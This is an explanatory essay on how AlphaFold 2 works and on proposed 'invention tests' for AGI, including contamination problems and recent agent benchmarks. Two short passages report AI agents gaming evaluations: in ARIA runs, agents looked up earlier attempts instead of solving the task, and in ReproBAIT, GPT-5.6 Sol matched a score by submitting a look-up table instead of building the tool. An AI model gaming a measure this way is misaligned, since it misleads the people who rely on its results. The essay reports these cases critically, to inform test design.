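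A protein is a chain of amino acids, small molecules that come in 20 common kinds. The chain folds into a three-dimensional shape, which strongly affects what the protein can do. Reading a chain's sequence costs no more than a few cents, according to *How is AI impacting science?* (Nielsen, 2023), but finding its shape by experiment usually takes months. *Highly accurate protein structure prediction with AlphaFold* (Jumper, Evans et al., 2021) reports known structures for around 100,000 different proteins, out of billions of known sequences.

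In 1961 Christian Anfinsen showed that an unfolded protein can refold by itself, which suggests that the sequence determines the shape. A computer should therefore be able to work out the shape from the sequence, but it can't try every possibility. If each of 100 amino acids could take only three positions, the chain would have 3^100 possible shapes, or about 5 × 10^47. A computer that checked a trillion shapes a second would need more than 10^28 years.

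A real protein can't be searching at random either. *Protein structure prediction by AlphaFold2* (Bouatta, Sorger and AlQuraishi, 2021) cites an estimate that a random search would take a protein of this length 10^52 years, whereas most simple proteins fold within seconds. Biologists call this Levinthal's paradox. Simulating the physical forces on every atom avoids a blind search, but it takes so much computation that it has worked only for small proteins of up to about 80 amino acids.

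### What DeepMind could build on

Experimental biologists had been depositing structures in the Protein Data Bank, a public archive, since the 1970s. By the time DeepMind trained AlphaFold 2, the archive held about 170,000 entries.

The field also had a trusted test. In the early 1990s several groups reported rapid progress, but some may have already known the structures they claimed to predict. John Moult and other scientists responded in 1994 with CASP, a contest that takes place every two years. The organisers collect the sequences of proteins whose structures nobody has published yet, and research groups send in predictions. Assessors then compare the predictions with the experimental structures without knowing which group made each prediction.

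The main score, GDT-TS, runs from 0 to 100. It is the average of the percentages of amino acids that the prediction places within 1, 2, 4 and 8 ångströms of their true positions. (An ångström, Å, is a ten-billionth of a metre, and a carbon atom is about 1.4 Å wide.) If the four percentages are 50%, 70%, 90% and 98%, the score is 77. Lupas, Pereira and colleagues explain in *The breakthrough in protein structure prediction* that a score around 20 is little better than random, while one above 95 is as good as a model built from experimental data.

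Biologists had also found a clue to protein shapes in evolution. In this invented example, four species have versions of the same protein:

| Species | Sequence |
|---|---|
| Human | A **E** G L S T **K** V |
| Hen | A **E** G I S T **K** V |
| Frog | A **K** G L S T **E** V |
| Yeast | A **K** G L S S **E** V |

E stands for a negatively charged amino acid and K for a positively charged one, so they attract each other. Whenever the second position changes from E to K, the seventh changes from K to E. The two positions probably touch in the folded protein, so a mutation in one would weaken the structure unless the other changed too.

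This clue was hard to use for many years because if A touches B and B touches C, then A and C may also change together without touching. From around 2010, researchers reduced the problem with statistical methods that considered all pairs at once, and deep learning later extracted more information from the same data. CASP scores barely improved between 2002 and 2016, then began to rise.

### From AlphaFold 1 to AlphaFold 2

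DeepMind first entered CASP in 2018, with AlphaFold 1. A neural network estimated the distance between every pair of amino acids, and a separate procedure then searched for a shape that fitted those distances. AlphaFold 1 won the contest but gave the best prediction for only about a third of the proteins.

One weakness of this approach is that the estimated distances can contradict each other. No shape can put A within 4 Å of B and B within 4 Å of C if A and C are 20 Å apart. The network had also learned to predict distances, when what biologists wanted was an accurate final shape. DeepMind replaced the design almost completely. AlphaFold 2 goes from the sequences to the positions of the atoms in a single trainable system:

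1. *Finding relatives.* Standard programs search databases for related sequences and line them up, as in the table above. They also look for known structures of related proteins, which can serve as templates. One of the databases covers 2.2 billion sequences.
2. *Setting up a table of pairs.* For a protein of 100 amino acids, this table has 100 rows and 100 columns. Each cell contains numbers that describe the relationship between two amino acids, including how close together they are likely to be. Jumper and colleagues call the table the pair representation.
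3. *Refining the alignment and the table together.* The Evoformer, a stack of 48 processing blocks, passes information back and forth between them. *AlphaFold 2 is here*, a blog post about the design, gives the intuition. If the alignment suggests that A and B touch, the table may imply that C and D are also close, and the network can then check the alignment for signs that C and D evolved together. The blocks also update each pair of amino acids using the other two sides of the triangles it belongs to. If A is 5 Å from B and B is 4 Å from C, A can't be more than 9 Å from C. No fixed rule enforces this limit, but the design makes it easy to learn.
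4. *Building the shape.* The structure module treats each amino acid as a separate rigid piece. All the pieces start at the same point, and the module rotates and moves them into place. It lets the chain come apart while it works, so it can correct one region without dragging the rest along. It also estimates how accurately it has placed each amino acid.
5. *Recycling.* The network takes its own output as an extra input and runs again, up to three more times. It finds the shape of some proteins within the first few blocks, but it kept rearranging one difficult coronavirus protein almost to the end.

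### Training and results

The team trained the network to reduce the difference between its predicted structures and the experimental ones. The team also hid parts of the alignments and had the network fill them in, which taught it how related sequences vary.

To get more training data, the team used the network's own predictions. They ran a trained version on about 356,000 sequences, kept the high-confidence predictions, and trained a new network from scratch on a mixture of 75% predicted and 25% experimental structures. The new network might have learned nothing from simply copying old predictions, so the team gave it shortened proteins and smaller alignments, which meant it had to reach the same answers from less information.

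The final network has 93 million adjustable numbers. Training one version took about 11 days on 128 cores of Google's AI chips, or roughly 34,000 core-hours. That figure excludes the earlier network that supplied the predictions, the other four versions that DeepMind trained for the contest, and all the experiments that led to the design.

| Contest | Best or DeepMind system | Median score, hardest proteins | Median score, all proteins |
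|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | Best entry | 40 | – |
| 2018 | AlphaFold 1 | 58.9 | 68.5 |
| 2020 | AlphaFold 2 | 87 | 92.4 |

At CASP14, the 2020 contest, AlphaFold 2's median backbone error was 0.96 Å, compared with 2.8 Å for the next best group. Both figures exclude the worst-fitting 5% of each protein. The gain since 2018 can't have come from newer experimental structures in the training set, because AlphaFold 2 trained only on structures released by the end of April 2018. It did have newer templates and larger sequence databases, but much of the improvement must have come from its design.

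### Why no single idea explains the result

In an ablation, researchers remove part of a system and measure how much worse it gets. Jumper and colleagues ablated two databases of sequences, many of them from microbes that biologists had never grown in a laboratory.

| Removed | Loss in mean score |
|---|---|
| The Big Fantastic Database | 0.4 points |
| MGnify | 0.7 points |
| Both | 6.1 points |

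Each database could largely replace the other, so removing only one had little effect. Removing both reduced accuracy by more than five times the sum of the separate losses. Even then, most proteins were barely affected, but a few lost more than 20 points.

Parts of the network overlap in a similar way. One of the most admired parts of AlphaFold 2 was invariant point attention, which lets the pieces in the structure module exchange information about their positions. In *The AlphaFold2 Method Paper* (2021), Mohammed AlQuraishi, who had built a rival system and reviewed the AlphaFold 2 paper before publication, says he was shocked that the system did almost as well without it. The system also did nearly as well without recycling, on his reading, but considerably worse with both removed. A commenter on his post objected that removing recycling alone did lower one of the scores noticeably.

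The Evoformer has two operations for updating triangles. Either one is enough for high accuracy, but using both is better. By contrast, a final step that uses conventional physics to correct unrealistic bonds doesn't improve the accuracy scores.

These results support AlQuraishi's view that AlphaFold 2 contains the equivalent of "six or seven solid ML papers". They don't show how hard each idea was to find, because a part that adds little to the finished network could still have helped its designers develop it.

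### The stages of the invention

Building the network was only one stage of the work, and DeepMind had help with nearly all the others.

| Stage | Who did most of it | What it involved |
|---|---|---|
| Choosing the problem | Biologists, then DeepMind | Recognising that an old biological problem suited deep learning |
| Finding data | Experimental biologists | Determining structures and sequences over several decades |
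| Setting a measure | CASP's organisers | Agreeing on a score and a fair way to apply it |
| Inventing the architecture | DeepMind | Combining new ideas with existing ones |
| Running failed experiments | DeepMind and the rest of the field | Finding out which plausible methods didn't work |
| Validating blind | CASP's organisers and assessors | Testing predictions against unpublished structures |
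| Recognising limits | DeepMind and outside scientists | Finding where the predictions were unreliable |

*Choosing the problem* took less originality than it might seem, since biologists had considered it important for half a century. DeepMind's contribution was to see that it resembled Go, which its programs had already mastered. Bouatta and colleagues name three things that made such games suitable for machine learning: a huge number of possibilities, a clear score and plenty of data. Protein structure prediction also had a huge number of possibilities and a clear score, and it had just enough data.

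The training data cost far more than the training run, and DeepMind paid for almost none of it. Lupas and colleagues credit the data to decades of work by trained scientists and "many billions of dollars in public investment".

*The architecture* was DeepMind's main achievement, but even here it drew on other people's ideas. Attention, the technique by which the Evoformer learns which parts of its input to combine, came from machine translation. AlQuraishi and another group had already built networks that predicted structure directly from sequence, although these were less accurate than the best conventional methods. Goldfeder and colleagues cite AlphaFold as a success for specialisation, and the triangles, for example, were designed for this one problem.

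*Failed experiments* are harder to trace, because Jumper and colleagues mostly describe what worked. Other groups had spent years on physical methods that did not scale to large proteins. DeepMind had to give up most of AlphaFold 1's design, even though AlphaFold 1 had won its contest. The team developed one of the triangle operations as a replacement for the other that needed less computation, then found that using both was best. For the contest, it ran the main part of the network several times on different selections of related sequences, and learned afterwards that this made predictions eight times slower and hardly any more accurate.

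*Blind validation* mattered because the results looked too good to be true. During the contest, the assessors knew AlphaFold 2 only as group 427, and one of them said the group had either nearly solved the problem or cheated. Lupas's laboratory had X-ray data from a protein whose structure it had failed to determine for almost a decade, so nobody could have looked up the answer. The laboratory solved the structure easily when it used AlphaFold 2's prediction as a starting point.

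The project took about two years after AlphaFold 1's first contest. The 2021 paper has 34 authors, including Hassabis and Oriol Vinyals, though an author list doesn't show how much time each person spent. AlQuraishi wrote in *AlphaFold2 @ CASP14* (2020) that he had expected this level of accuracy only towards the end of the 2020s. After reading the full paper, he estimated that academic researchers would have needed at least another five or six years to match it.

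### Rebuilding AlphaFold

Other researchers caught up much faster once they knew that the problem could be solved. DeepMind outlined AlphaFold 2 in a talk at the end of 2020, which AlQuraishi criticised for leaving out almost all the details. By the following summer, David Baker's group at the University of Washington had built RoseTTAFold, which had a related design and came close to AlphaFold 2's accuracy. The group still had to invent a good deal, but it knew which general approach to try.

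OpenFold is a much closer copy. DeepMind had published AlphaFold 2's design and prediction code, but not its training code. Ahdritz, Bouatta and colleagues wrote their own training code, assembled new alignments and trained a network from scratch that matched AlphaFold 2. Their paper also has 34 authors, so reproduction can take a lot of work too, but it doesn't require anyone to discover the Evoformer or risk years on an approach that may fail. By 2026 one person could write a readable version of AlphaFold 2 in about 8,000 lines of code, which *The Annotated AlphaFold2* explains step by step.

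AlQuraishi distinguishes scientific problems from engineering problems. Engineers may need enormous resources, but they know roughly which pieces have to fit together. Before AlphaFold 2, nobody knew which pieces would solve the protein structure problem or whether the solution would take two years or fifty.

OpenFold also let researchers test how much the design contributes. Nielsen reports that when its developers trained it on only 1,000 experimental structures, it did slightly better than AlphaFold 1, and with 10,000 it was about as good as the full version. A good design can evidently make up for having far fewer structures, although OpenFold still used the sequence databases. DeepMind could not have known this in advance, and it needed a large archive of structures to compare designs and check their predictions.

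### What AlphaFold does not solve

AlphaFold 2 predicts a protein's final shape but does not explain how the protein folds into it, so Levinthal's paradox remains. For this reason, Chemistry World argued that AlphaFold evades the protein-folding problem more than it solves it. Lupas and colleagues are more generous and think AlphaFold 2 has, in most cases, solved the narrower problem of finding a single protein's structure, provided that it has access to the databases. Both judgments are reasonable, because "protein folding" can refer to either problem.

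AlphaFold 2 does not solve even the narrower problem in every case. Its accuracy falls substantially when the databases contain fewer than about 30 related sequences. It is also much weaker on proteins whose shape depends mainly on contact with different proteins, because it predicts one chain at a time. Later versions extended the method to groups of molecules.

Many proteins have no single correct shape, because they switch between several as they work or contain floppy regions that never settle. AlphaFold 2 was trained mostly on structures determined from crystals, which hold proteins still, so Bouatta and colleagues suggest thinking of it as predicting the structure a protein would have under common crystallisation conditions. At CASP14 it scored below 70 on five proteins, including two whose structures came from nuclear magnetic resonance (NMR), a technique that doesn't need crystals.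 Errors in the NMR structures may partly explain those two scores, since a 2022 comparison of 904 human proteins found that AlphaFold's predictions were usually more accurate than the NMR structures.

Chemistry World also objected, before DeepMind published the paper, that users couldn't tell good predictions from bad ones without doing an experiment. AlphaFold 2's confidence estimates partly answer this objection. Jumper and colleagues compared them with the measured accuracy of predictions for more than 10,000 protein chains and found a correlation of 0.76. This correlation is strong enough for biologists to use the estimates to decide which predictions to trust more, but not to replace experiments when a small error would matter.

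An accurate structure may still leave a protein's function unclear, because proteins with similar shapes can do different jobs. It is also only a small part of what is needed to find a drug. Chemists have to design a molecule that binds to the protein, and even then the treatment can fail if the protein is the wrong target for the disease.

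## The invention test and the case for and against it

The idea behind the invention test appears in *Response to Blake Richards* (2022), in which the AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes replies to Richards's argument that AGI is not a coherent concept. Byrnes contrasts two pictures of advanced AI, one of a fancier version of GPT or AlphaFold and the other of a system as general as a very competent human. If someone asks the general system to fold proteins and it doesn't know how, it downloads AlphaFold. If AlphaFold doesn't exist, it starts reading papers and textbooks "and goes about inventing AlphaFold!"

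Byrnes uses "AGI" only for the general system. In a later post, *Artificial General Intelligence*, he predicts that algorithms will eventually do everything human brains can, including "inventing new science & tech from scratch", and says that no such AI existed at the time. A commenter doubted the contrast, arguing that better reasoning, longer context and a robot body could gradually turn a language model into the general system. Byrnes had already accepted in 2022 that there is no sharp line between the two.

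In another online discussion, a commenter played down AGI as "just an AI for writing AI", reasoning that the AIs it wrote would have much the same limits as the ones people write.

Neither of them turned the idea into a test. Byrnes doesn't say how good the tool must be, how long the AI may take or how much help it may have. An AI that "goes about" inventing something is making a serious attempt, which may fail, so a pass-or-fail standard is stricter than anything in his reply.

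### Making the tool instead of doing the task

Richards said that no system would ever do protein folding, prediction, traffic management and the manufacture of new materials, and also chat about your grandmother's latest visit. Byrnes puts the words "building a system for" in front of each item. The claim then becomes that no single system could build all of these tools, which is much less obvious.

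Byrnes gives the example of a young John von Neumann, the mathematician, with the scientific literature, a cluster of computers and 30 years. He asks whether von Neumann could build a first-rate system for predicting protein structures, and whether he could build a robot traffic guard if he also had a robotics laboratory and some technicians. Byrnes answers "maybe" to both.

A general system therefore doesn't have to fold proteins itself if it can make the tool that does. The No Free Lunch theorem doesn't rule this out, because the system only has to build tools for problems with enough pattern for a tool to exploit. Richards had conceded much of this. He said that the theorem covers many bizarre tasks nobody cares about, and that humans prove human-level generality is possible. He still doubted that a system could do everything people might *want*, but admitted that he had no mathematical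 proof.

The disagreement is about how far the skill of building tools carries over from one field to another. Byrnes grants that folding proteins and directing traffic have nothing in common, but thinks that working out what system would solve a problem, and then building it, is much the same skill everywhere. This is plausible for machine learning. Someone who has built a program to recognise tumours already knows to keep some data back for testing, and would do the same with proteins. It is less clear for a materials factory, another of his examples, where the builder has to buy land and hire people. Von Neumann is also a favourable example, because he was one of the ablest mathematicians of the 20th century.

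Byrnes adds that an AI could copy itself, train other AIs to help it, and perhaps think 100 times faster than a person. At that speed, 30 years of thinking would take less than four months, although an 11-day training run would be no shorter. He would count the whole team of AIs as one AGI. That makes the test easier to pass, but it seems fair because AlphaFold was also a team effort, with 34 authors on the paper.

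### Three versions of the test

"Invent a tool like AlphaFold" could describe tasks of very different difficulty. The table lists three, with rules that testers could use. The numbers are illustrative, but testers would have to choose numbers before they started.

| | Reproduction | Invention to order | Open invention |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task | Rebuild a tool from its published design | Invent a tool for a stated goal, using supplied data | Choose a problem and invent a tool for it |
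| Knowledge cutoff | Before the tool appeared; testers then supply the paper | Before anyone solved the problem | The present day |
| Budget | Three times the original training run; three months | Fifty times the training run of a comparable tool; two years | A fixed sum for computing, data and experiments; five years |
| Permitted help | Repairs to the machines | Repairs, and factual answers about the data | Services that any laboratory could buy |
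| Blind scoring | Match the original tool on unpublished cases | Halve the error of the best existing method on unpublished cases | Experts rate the problem without knowing who chose it; outsiders test the tool on new cases |

*Reproduction* mainly tests engineering, as the OpenFold project did.

*Invention to order* comes closest to what DeepMind did between its two contests. A cutoff at the end of 2018 would let the system learn about AlphaFold 1 but not AlphaFold 2. Fifty times the compute of AlphaFold 2's final training run is about 1.7 million core-hours. The multiple of fifty is a guess, because the published compute figure leaves out the experiments that led to the design.

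The rule about help is important because even a single question can reveal part of the design. Telling the system which species a sequence came from is harmless, but asking "Have you tried predicting the positions of the atoms directly?" supplies an important part of AlphaFold 2's design. Testers should therefore keep every message and have someone check them for hints.

Even stating the goal gives the system a hint if it can infer that the problem has a solution, as the groups that caught up with AlphaFold 2 could. Testers could include problems that nobody has solved, a few of which may be impossible with the data supplied, and give credit for knowing when to stop.

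*Open invention* is the hardest version to score, because a system that chooses its own problem can choose an easy one. Experts could rate its proposal alongside proposals from human research groups. In a blog post about the paper by Goldfeder and colleagues, Natnael Getahun asks whether a general system would have thought to take on AlphaFold's problem, which many people thought was unsolvable. He suggests a "Galileo Test", in which an AI has to disagree with the general consensus for the sake of what is right. Biologists already wanted a solution to AlphaFold's problem, so a system would have had to disagree with them only about whether one was feasible. The experts should therefore rate how useful a solution would be and ignore how likely it seems.

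### Seven stages in a row

Open invention includes all seven stages of the work behind AlphaFold, from choosing the problem to recognising the tool's limits. If a system has an 80% chance of succeeding at each stage, and the stages are independent, its chance of succeeding at all seven is 0.8^7, or about 21%.

| Chance at each stage | All of three stages | All of seven stages |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | 51% | 21% |
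| 90% | 73% | 48% |
| 95% | 86% | 70% |
| 99% | 97% | 93% |

The middle column roughly fits invention to order. The testers supply the problem, the data and the measure, and carry out the blind validation. The system still has to invent the design, learn from failed experiments and find out where its tool is unreliable.

In practice, the stages are unlikely to be independent, because some problems will be easier for a system than others at every stage. If the chance of success at each stage is 95% for half of the problems and 65% for the other half, the average is still 80%, but the chance of finishing all seven stages rises to 37%.

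Second attempts help even more. A system that noticed every failure and could redo each stage once would have a 96% chance of success per stage and 75% overall. But failures can be hard to notice. If the training data accidentally includes some of the test proteins, the results look better than they should, and nothing prompts the system to redo the stage.

Testers also have to count the runs that fail completely. If each run has a 21% chance of success, at least one of ten independent runs will succeed about 90% of the time, so a company that reported only its best run could make an unreliable system look capable. People's memory of human inventions has a similar bias, since many groups worked on protein structure and most people remember only the one that won.

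### Nearly everyone would fail

The most common objection to a test this demanding is that most people would fail it. Hardly anyone could lead the invention of a system like AlphaFold, and nobody invented AlphaFold alone. If general intelligence requires this ability, then most nurses, judges and biology professors lack general intelligence, even though people are the usual example of it.

Defenders of a high bar reply that AGI matters because it could do what only rare people and teams achieve. Most people never invent a drug or a new kind of engine, so a definition that an average person meets could miss the ability that would change the world. This is a good reason to watch for inventive systems, but it doesn't show that a system that can't invent lacks general intelligence, just as it doesn't show that the nurse lacks it.

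A commenter on Byrnes's post described general intelligence much more modestly, as something an unmotivated undergraduate has. He wrote that when he faces an unfamiliar task, he finds some examples, learns from them and then tries it. He thought a future GPT might do the same without another major advance.

Testers could respond by comparing the AI with a team, or by asking for smaller inventions, such as a program that detects a failing water pump from its sound. A competent engineer might make that in a month. Many more people could pass such a test, and testers could realistically set fifty of these tasks in different fields.

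### One invention does not show breadth

A system could invent a second AlphaFold and still be narrow. It might design neural networks superbly but be unable to settle a dispute between two tenants or plan a week of meals. Supporters of the test can answer that inventing such a tool takes reading, programming, planning and judging evidence, so success would show some breadth. It would, but only the breadth needed for one occupation, AI research.

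Byrnes's argument is about a system that can make tools for proteins, traffic and factories, so a single tool tests only a small part of that ability. A better test would draw several problems from unrelated fields after the developers had stopped changing the system. Some of the problems should lack a clear score or plenty of data, because a system might be able to invent tools only where it has both, as with proteins.

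### Today's models have read the paper

The training data for models of late 2026 almost certainly includes descriptions of AlphaFold 2, so a model that "invented" it now could be repeating what was in that data.

One possible remedy is to disguise the problem. *AInstein*, by Mishra, Sahu and colleagues, strips landmark discoveries of their technical terms and presents them as puzzles, to separate reasoning from recall. *Null Controls Are Necessary but Not Sufficient* (2026) shows how much difference names can make. A 20-billion-parameter model had to say which of two explanations, such as Einstein's relativity and Lorentz's aether theory, was the reinterpretation. It was right in 87% of 60 trials with the real names and in 48% with disguised names, when guessing would give 50%.

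Memory probably doesn't explain the whole drop. Two of the five episodes were artificial controls, which the model presumably hadn't read about, yet its accuracy on them also fell, from 83% to 25%. Removing the names may have removed useful meaning too. Renaming didn't disguise relativity, where accuracy stayed at 100% because the formula is recognisable whatever its symbols are called. AlphaFold's problem would be just as easy to recognise, since few other problems involve strings made from 20 kinds of symbol that fold into three-dimensional chains.

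Tests set in invented worlds avoid this difficulty. ARIA (2026), a British research funding agency, tests whether AI agents can discover the hidden rules of simulated worlds. In early runs, agents with access to old logs or shared folders sometimes tried to look up previous attempts instead of working out the rules. An invention test would have to block access to the system's own earlier attempts as well as the published answers.

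Testers can also use real discoveries that are too recent for the model to know, as Thomas Wolf, a co-founder of the AI company Hugging Face, has suggested. Uzunoglu, Revsine and colleagues did this on a small scale in *Tracing the Scientific Discovery Capacity of LLMs to Their Training Data* (2026). They trained models to propose chemical formulas with given properties and changes to DNA with given effects. A proposal counted as a discovery only if it exactly matched a result dated after the model's knowledge cutoff. This is a good way to score an invention test, although proposing a formula is a far smaller task than building a tool.

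Under their theory's assumptions, a model that makes discoveries must also make false guesses at a proportional rate. If each plausible conjecture has a 10% chance of being true, the model should produce about nine false ones for every discovery. Testers should therefore budget for many failures and judge only the tool that the system finally submits.

An unsolved problem protects best against leaked answers, because nobody has the answer yet. But testers may wait years without learning whether the system was weak or the problem was impossible.

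### The Einstein test

Demis Hassabis has proposed a test that handles contamination by moving the training cutoff back a century. Asia Business Daily's *DeepMind CEO* reports his suggestion that developers train an AI only on knowledge available up to 1911, then see whether it could derive general relativity, Einstein's 1915 theory of gravity. He said an AI that could do this would be AGI. He has also asked whether a system could have invented the game of Go, which is much harder than playing it well.

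The Einstein test is like invention to order, except that the product is a theory and there is no score to improve. *LLMs can't jump* (Zahavy, 2026), a position paper from Google DeepMind, explains why the lack of a score matters. In 1911 Newton's theory of gravity fitted almost every measurement. The one known exception was a tiny shift in Mercury's orbit, which astronomers had tried to explain with a hypothetical planet called Vulcan. A system that learned only by reducing its errors would have had almost no error to reduce. Protein researchers, by contrast, could see from every contest how bad their predictions were.

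Zahavy thinks a modern language model could plausibly derive general relativity from Einstein's physical assumptions but couldn't come up with those assumptions itself. He argues that coming up with them takes something like Einstein's thought experiments, and that a model would need a consistent simulation of the physical world to perform these. His argument rests on a single historical case, and nobody has tested it experimentally. If he is right, a system could invent an AlphaFold and still fail the Einstein test.

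A system with a 1911 cutoff that had read Einstein's papers would start with a large part of the creative step done. Einstein published special relativity in 1905, and by 1911 he had also published the idea that acceleration and gravity are indistinguishable, which is one of the central assumptions on Zahavy's list. A 1904 cutoff would test originality better but make the task much harder.

Einstein also had help, from the mathematician Marcel Grossmann, with the geometry of curved spaces. In 1913 the two came close to the right equations, but set them aside because they wrongly decided that the equations didn't reduce to Newton's law in simple cases. Einstein needed two more years to correct the mistake, so a test that stopped at the first wrong answer would have failed him.

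### Models trained only on old text

Researchers have begun to build the kind of model Hassabis's test would need. *Introducing talkie* (2026) describes a 13-billion-parameter model trained on English text from before 1931. Levine, Duvenaud and Radford suggest asking such models for inventions that came after the cutoff, such as Igor Sikorsky's 1935 helicopter patent or Alan Turing's 1936 paper on computation, but they don't report trying this.

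They did test whether models that had never read about digital computers could learn to program. Each model saw a few examples of Python code and had 100 chances at each problem. Every correct answer was either a single simple line or a small change to one of the examples. In the best case, the model saw a function that encoded a message by shifting each letter five places, and wrote the decoder by changing a plus sign to a minus. That suggests some grasp of how to undo an operation, but the task is far simpler than designing a neural network.

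In *A Language Model from 1913*, Luo, Shinnick and colleagues (2026) built TypewriterLM, whose cutoff is close to the one Hassabis chose. They compared several models on two sets of school science questions, most with four possible answers.

| Model | Text up to | Parameters | Easier questions | Harder questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-1900 | 1900 | 3.3 billion | 36.7% | 23.9% |
| TypewriterLM | 1913 | 7.2 billion | 43.3% | 27.9% |
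| Talkie | 1930 | 13 billion | 55.8% | 35.6% |
| Qwen3-4B | 2025 | 4 billion | 77.4% | 51.6% |

TypewriterLM does barely better than guessing on the harder questions, so it has no realistic chance of deriving general relativity. The comparison is somewhat unfair to the old models because some questions assume later knowledge. When Levine and colleagues removed such questions from their own tests, the gap between Talkie and a modern twin roughly halved.

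Later knowledge can also get into these models. Talkie has information about Franklin Roosevelt's presidency, the United Nations and the division of Germany after the Second World War, although Levine and colleagues call models of this kind "contamination-free by construction". Old books can contain modern introductions, footnotes or library stamps. Training a model to hold a conversation adds another risk. Talkie's developers, for example, used Claude models to judge its answers and to chat with it. Luo and colleagues were stricter, accepting a training answer only if its words came from a document dated 1913 or earlier, apart from a short list of words such as "the" and "this".

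The shortage of text may be harder to overcome. TypewriterLM was trained on 54 billion tokens (words or pieces of words). Only 0.13% of them come from scientific papers in the Royal Society's collection, though many of the books in the training data also cover science. The text is in English, but Einstein and many of the physicists he read published in German. Poor scanning also wastes some of the text. In one experiment by Levine and colleagues, models trained on ordinary machine transcriptions learned only 30% as efficiently as models trained on human ones. They estimate that they could collect more than a trillion tokens, enough for a model about as capable as the original ChatGPT.

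If such a model failed the Einstein test, nobody could tell whether AI lacks originality or the model had too little training text. An AlphaFold test with a 2018 cutoff would largely avoid this problem, because the internet of 2018 held far more text, including a great deal about proteins and machine learning. Luo and colleagues report that other teams have already trained models with yearly cutoffs from 2000 to 2024, the largest with 4 billion parameters. Someone would have to train a much bigger one without using any later model in its training. That would be expensive, but more practical than waiting for a capable model with a 1911 cutoff.

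### Is passing necessary or sufficient for AGI?

Inventing an AlphaFold isn't necessary for AGI if the standard is matching a typical or well-educated adult, or doing most paid work. It isn't strictly necessary even on Byrnes's view, which requires the general ability to work out new problems and build whatever is needed to solve them. Someone with that ability, such as von Neumann, might still have failed at predicting protein structures, even if he could have solved a traffic problem.

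Passing any version of the test once isn't sufficient either, because a system specialized in AI research might do it. Hassabis's claim that a system that could derive general relativity would be AGI has the same weakness, since such a system might be unable to do an accountant's job. Passing open invention in several unrelated fields, with few failed runs, would be much stronger evidence. A system that did so would have most of what Byrnes means by AGI, though it might still be unable to make coffee in a stranger's kitchen.

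## How close current systems come to inventing such a tool

Nobody appears to have published an experiment in which an AI chose a scientific problem and independently invented a tool like AlphaFold to solve it. Several projects from 2025 and 2026 cover parts of that work, and they differ mainly in how much people had done beforehand. As *The Past and Future of AI Scientists* (2026) points out, people generally define the problem, the data and the measure of success for a predictive model such as AlphaFold 2. An AI would have to do much of this itself to pass the invention test.

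### Systems that improve programs

AlphaEvolve, which Google DeepMind introduced in 2025, uses language models to improve code. *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale* (2025) explains that the system keeps a population of programs. A language model changes some of the better ones, an evaluator runs and scores the new versions, and the best of those become starting points for the next round.

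Suppose a user wants to fit as many boxes as possible into a lorry. The user writes a crude program that packs the boxes in the order they arrive, and an evaluator that counts how many fit. The model might change the program to load the largest boxes first. If more boxes then fit, AlphaEvolve keeps the new program and continues to change it.

AlphaEvolve has found new algorithms this way. *Towards Scientific Intelligence* (2025) lists applications to scheduling in data centres, matrix multiplication, circuit design and compiler code. But a person must supply the instructions, a starting program and the evaluator, according to *Adapting AlphaEvolve to Optimize Fully Homomorphic Encryption on TPUs* (2026). Getting these right can be a large part of the work. If the lorry's owner forgot to forbid overlapping boxes, the best-scoring program would put them all in the same corner. *Intentmaking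 and Sensemaking* (2026) reports that experts spent many months discovering the hidden constraints that would guide AlphaEvolve to valid solutions.

A second Google system, Empirical Research Assistance (ERA), comes closer to inventing something like AlphaFold because it produces scientific tools. *An AI system to help scientists write expert-level empirical software* (Aygün, Belyaeva et al., 2025) describes how ERA combines a language model with a tree search, which can return to an earlier version of a program and try a different change. ERA wrote expert-level software for tasks such as predicting the activity of neurons in zebrafish. It reached that level when it drew on research ideas from outside sources, and it always worked towards a given quality score. AlphaFold 2 met a higher standard than "expert-level" in 2020, when it was far more accurate than any rival.

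### Agents that build biological models

*ReproBAIT* (Muthupandiyan, Dur and colleagues, 2026), published in October 2026 by the UK AI Security Institute and SecureBio, is the closest published work to the reproduction version of the invention test. It tested whether coding agents could rebuild three biological tools. ProteinMPNN does roughly the reverse of AlphaFold's job by designing a sequence that should fold into a given protein shape. RFdiffusion3 generates new protein structures, and the agents had to reproduce only its simplest function. The third was a closed-source tool that designs molecules.

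The agents received the training data, a target score, and either the abstract of the original paper or the whole paper. They had 12 hours, one graphics processor and no internet access. Muthupandiyan and colleagues then tested each rebuilt tool and expressed its score as a percentage of the original tool's. The table gives the average of three attempts.

| Agent | ProteinMPNN, abstract only | ProteinMPNN, full paper | RFdiffusion3, full paper |
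|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 101.0% | 109.5% | 22.8% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 82.1% | 90.5% | 99.6%, but by copying |
| Kimi K3 | 87.1% | 92.0% | 0% |
| Qwen3.8-2.4T | 67.9% | 76.7% | 18.2% |

On the molecular design tool, all four agents averaged within 2% of the original. Opus 5 beat the original's score on ProteinMPNN, which is more impressive because the tool's own training code reached only 89% of that score in the same 12 hours. This doesn't mean that Opus 5 built a better tool, since it had optimised for a single measure. An attempt at ProteinMPNN cost about $19 on average.

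The RFdiffusion3 task shows that such a measure can be misleading. GPT-5.6 Sol matched the original tool's score by submitting a look-up table of known protein structures instead of training a model to generate new ones. Opus 5's two best attempts scored about 60%, but almost none of their proteins contained a β-sheet, a common structural element that appeared in 98 of the original's 100 proteins. The time limit may have been too strict for this task, because the original training code scored zero under it.

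The agents may also have benefited from remembering ProteinMPNN, which dates from 2022 and has public code. In 17 of 24 attempts, an AI judge found signs that they had recalled details of it. Even without memory, the abstract gives an agent some idea of how the tool works. To make the experiment something like a test of inventing a tool on request, testers would have to withhold the abstract and ask for a better score than that of any existing tool.

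*AgentFold* (2026) comes a little closer to that, because its agents try to improve a protein-structure predictor. They start from a cut-down version of ESMFold, an existing predictor. They propose changes to its code, fix bugs, train each new version and record what failed. People chose the starting model, the 1,000 training proteins and the scoring measures. The agents tried about 80 versions, using about 5,000 hours of processor time.

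The agents' best version raised lDDT, a measure of local accuracy based on the distances between neighbouring atoms, from 0.232 to 0.285 on a scale from 0 to 1. The overall shape barely improved, with a version of the GDT-TS score rising from 56.4 to 56.9. A control that used the same language models but chose its actions at random achieved just over half of the lDDT gain, reaching 0.260. The agents used the same proteins to select the best version and to report its score, so the reported score may be slightly too high. The improvement persisted when the researchers repeated the training and when they used a deeper network, but nobody has shown that it carries over to the strongest predictors.

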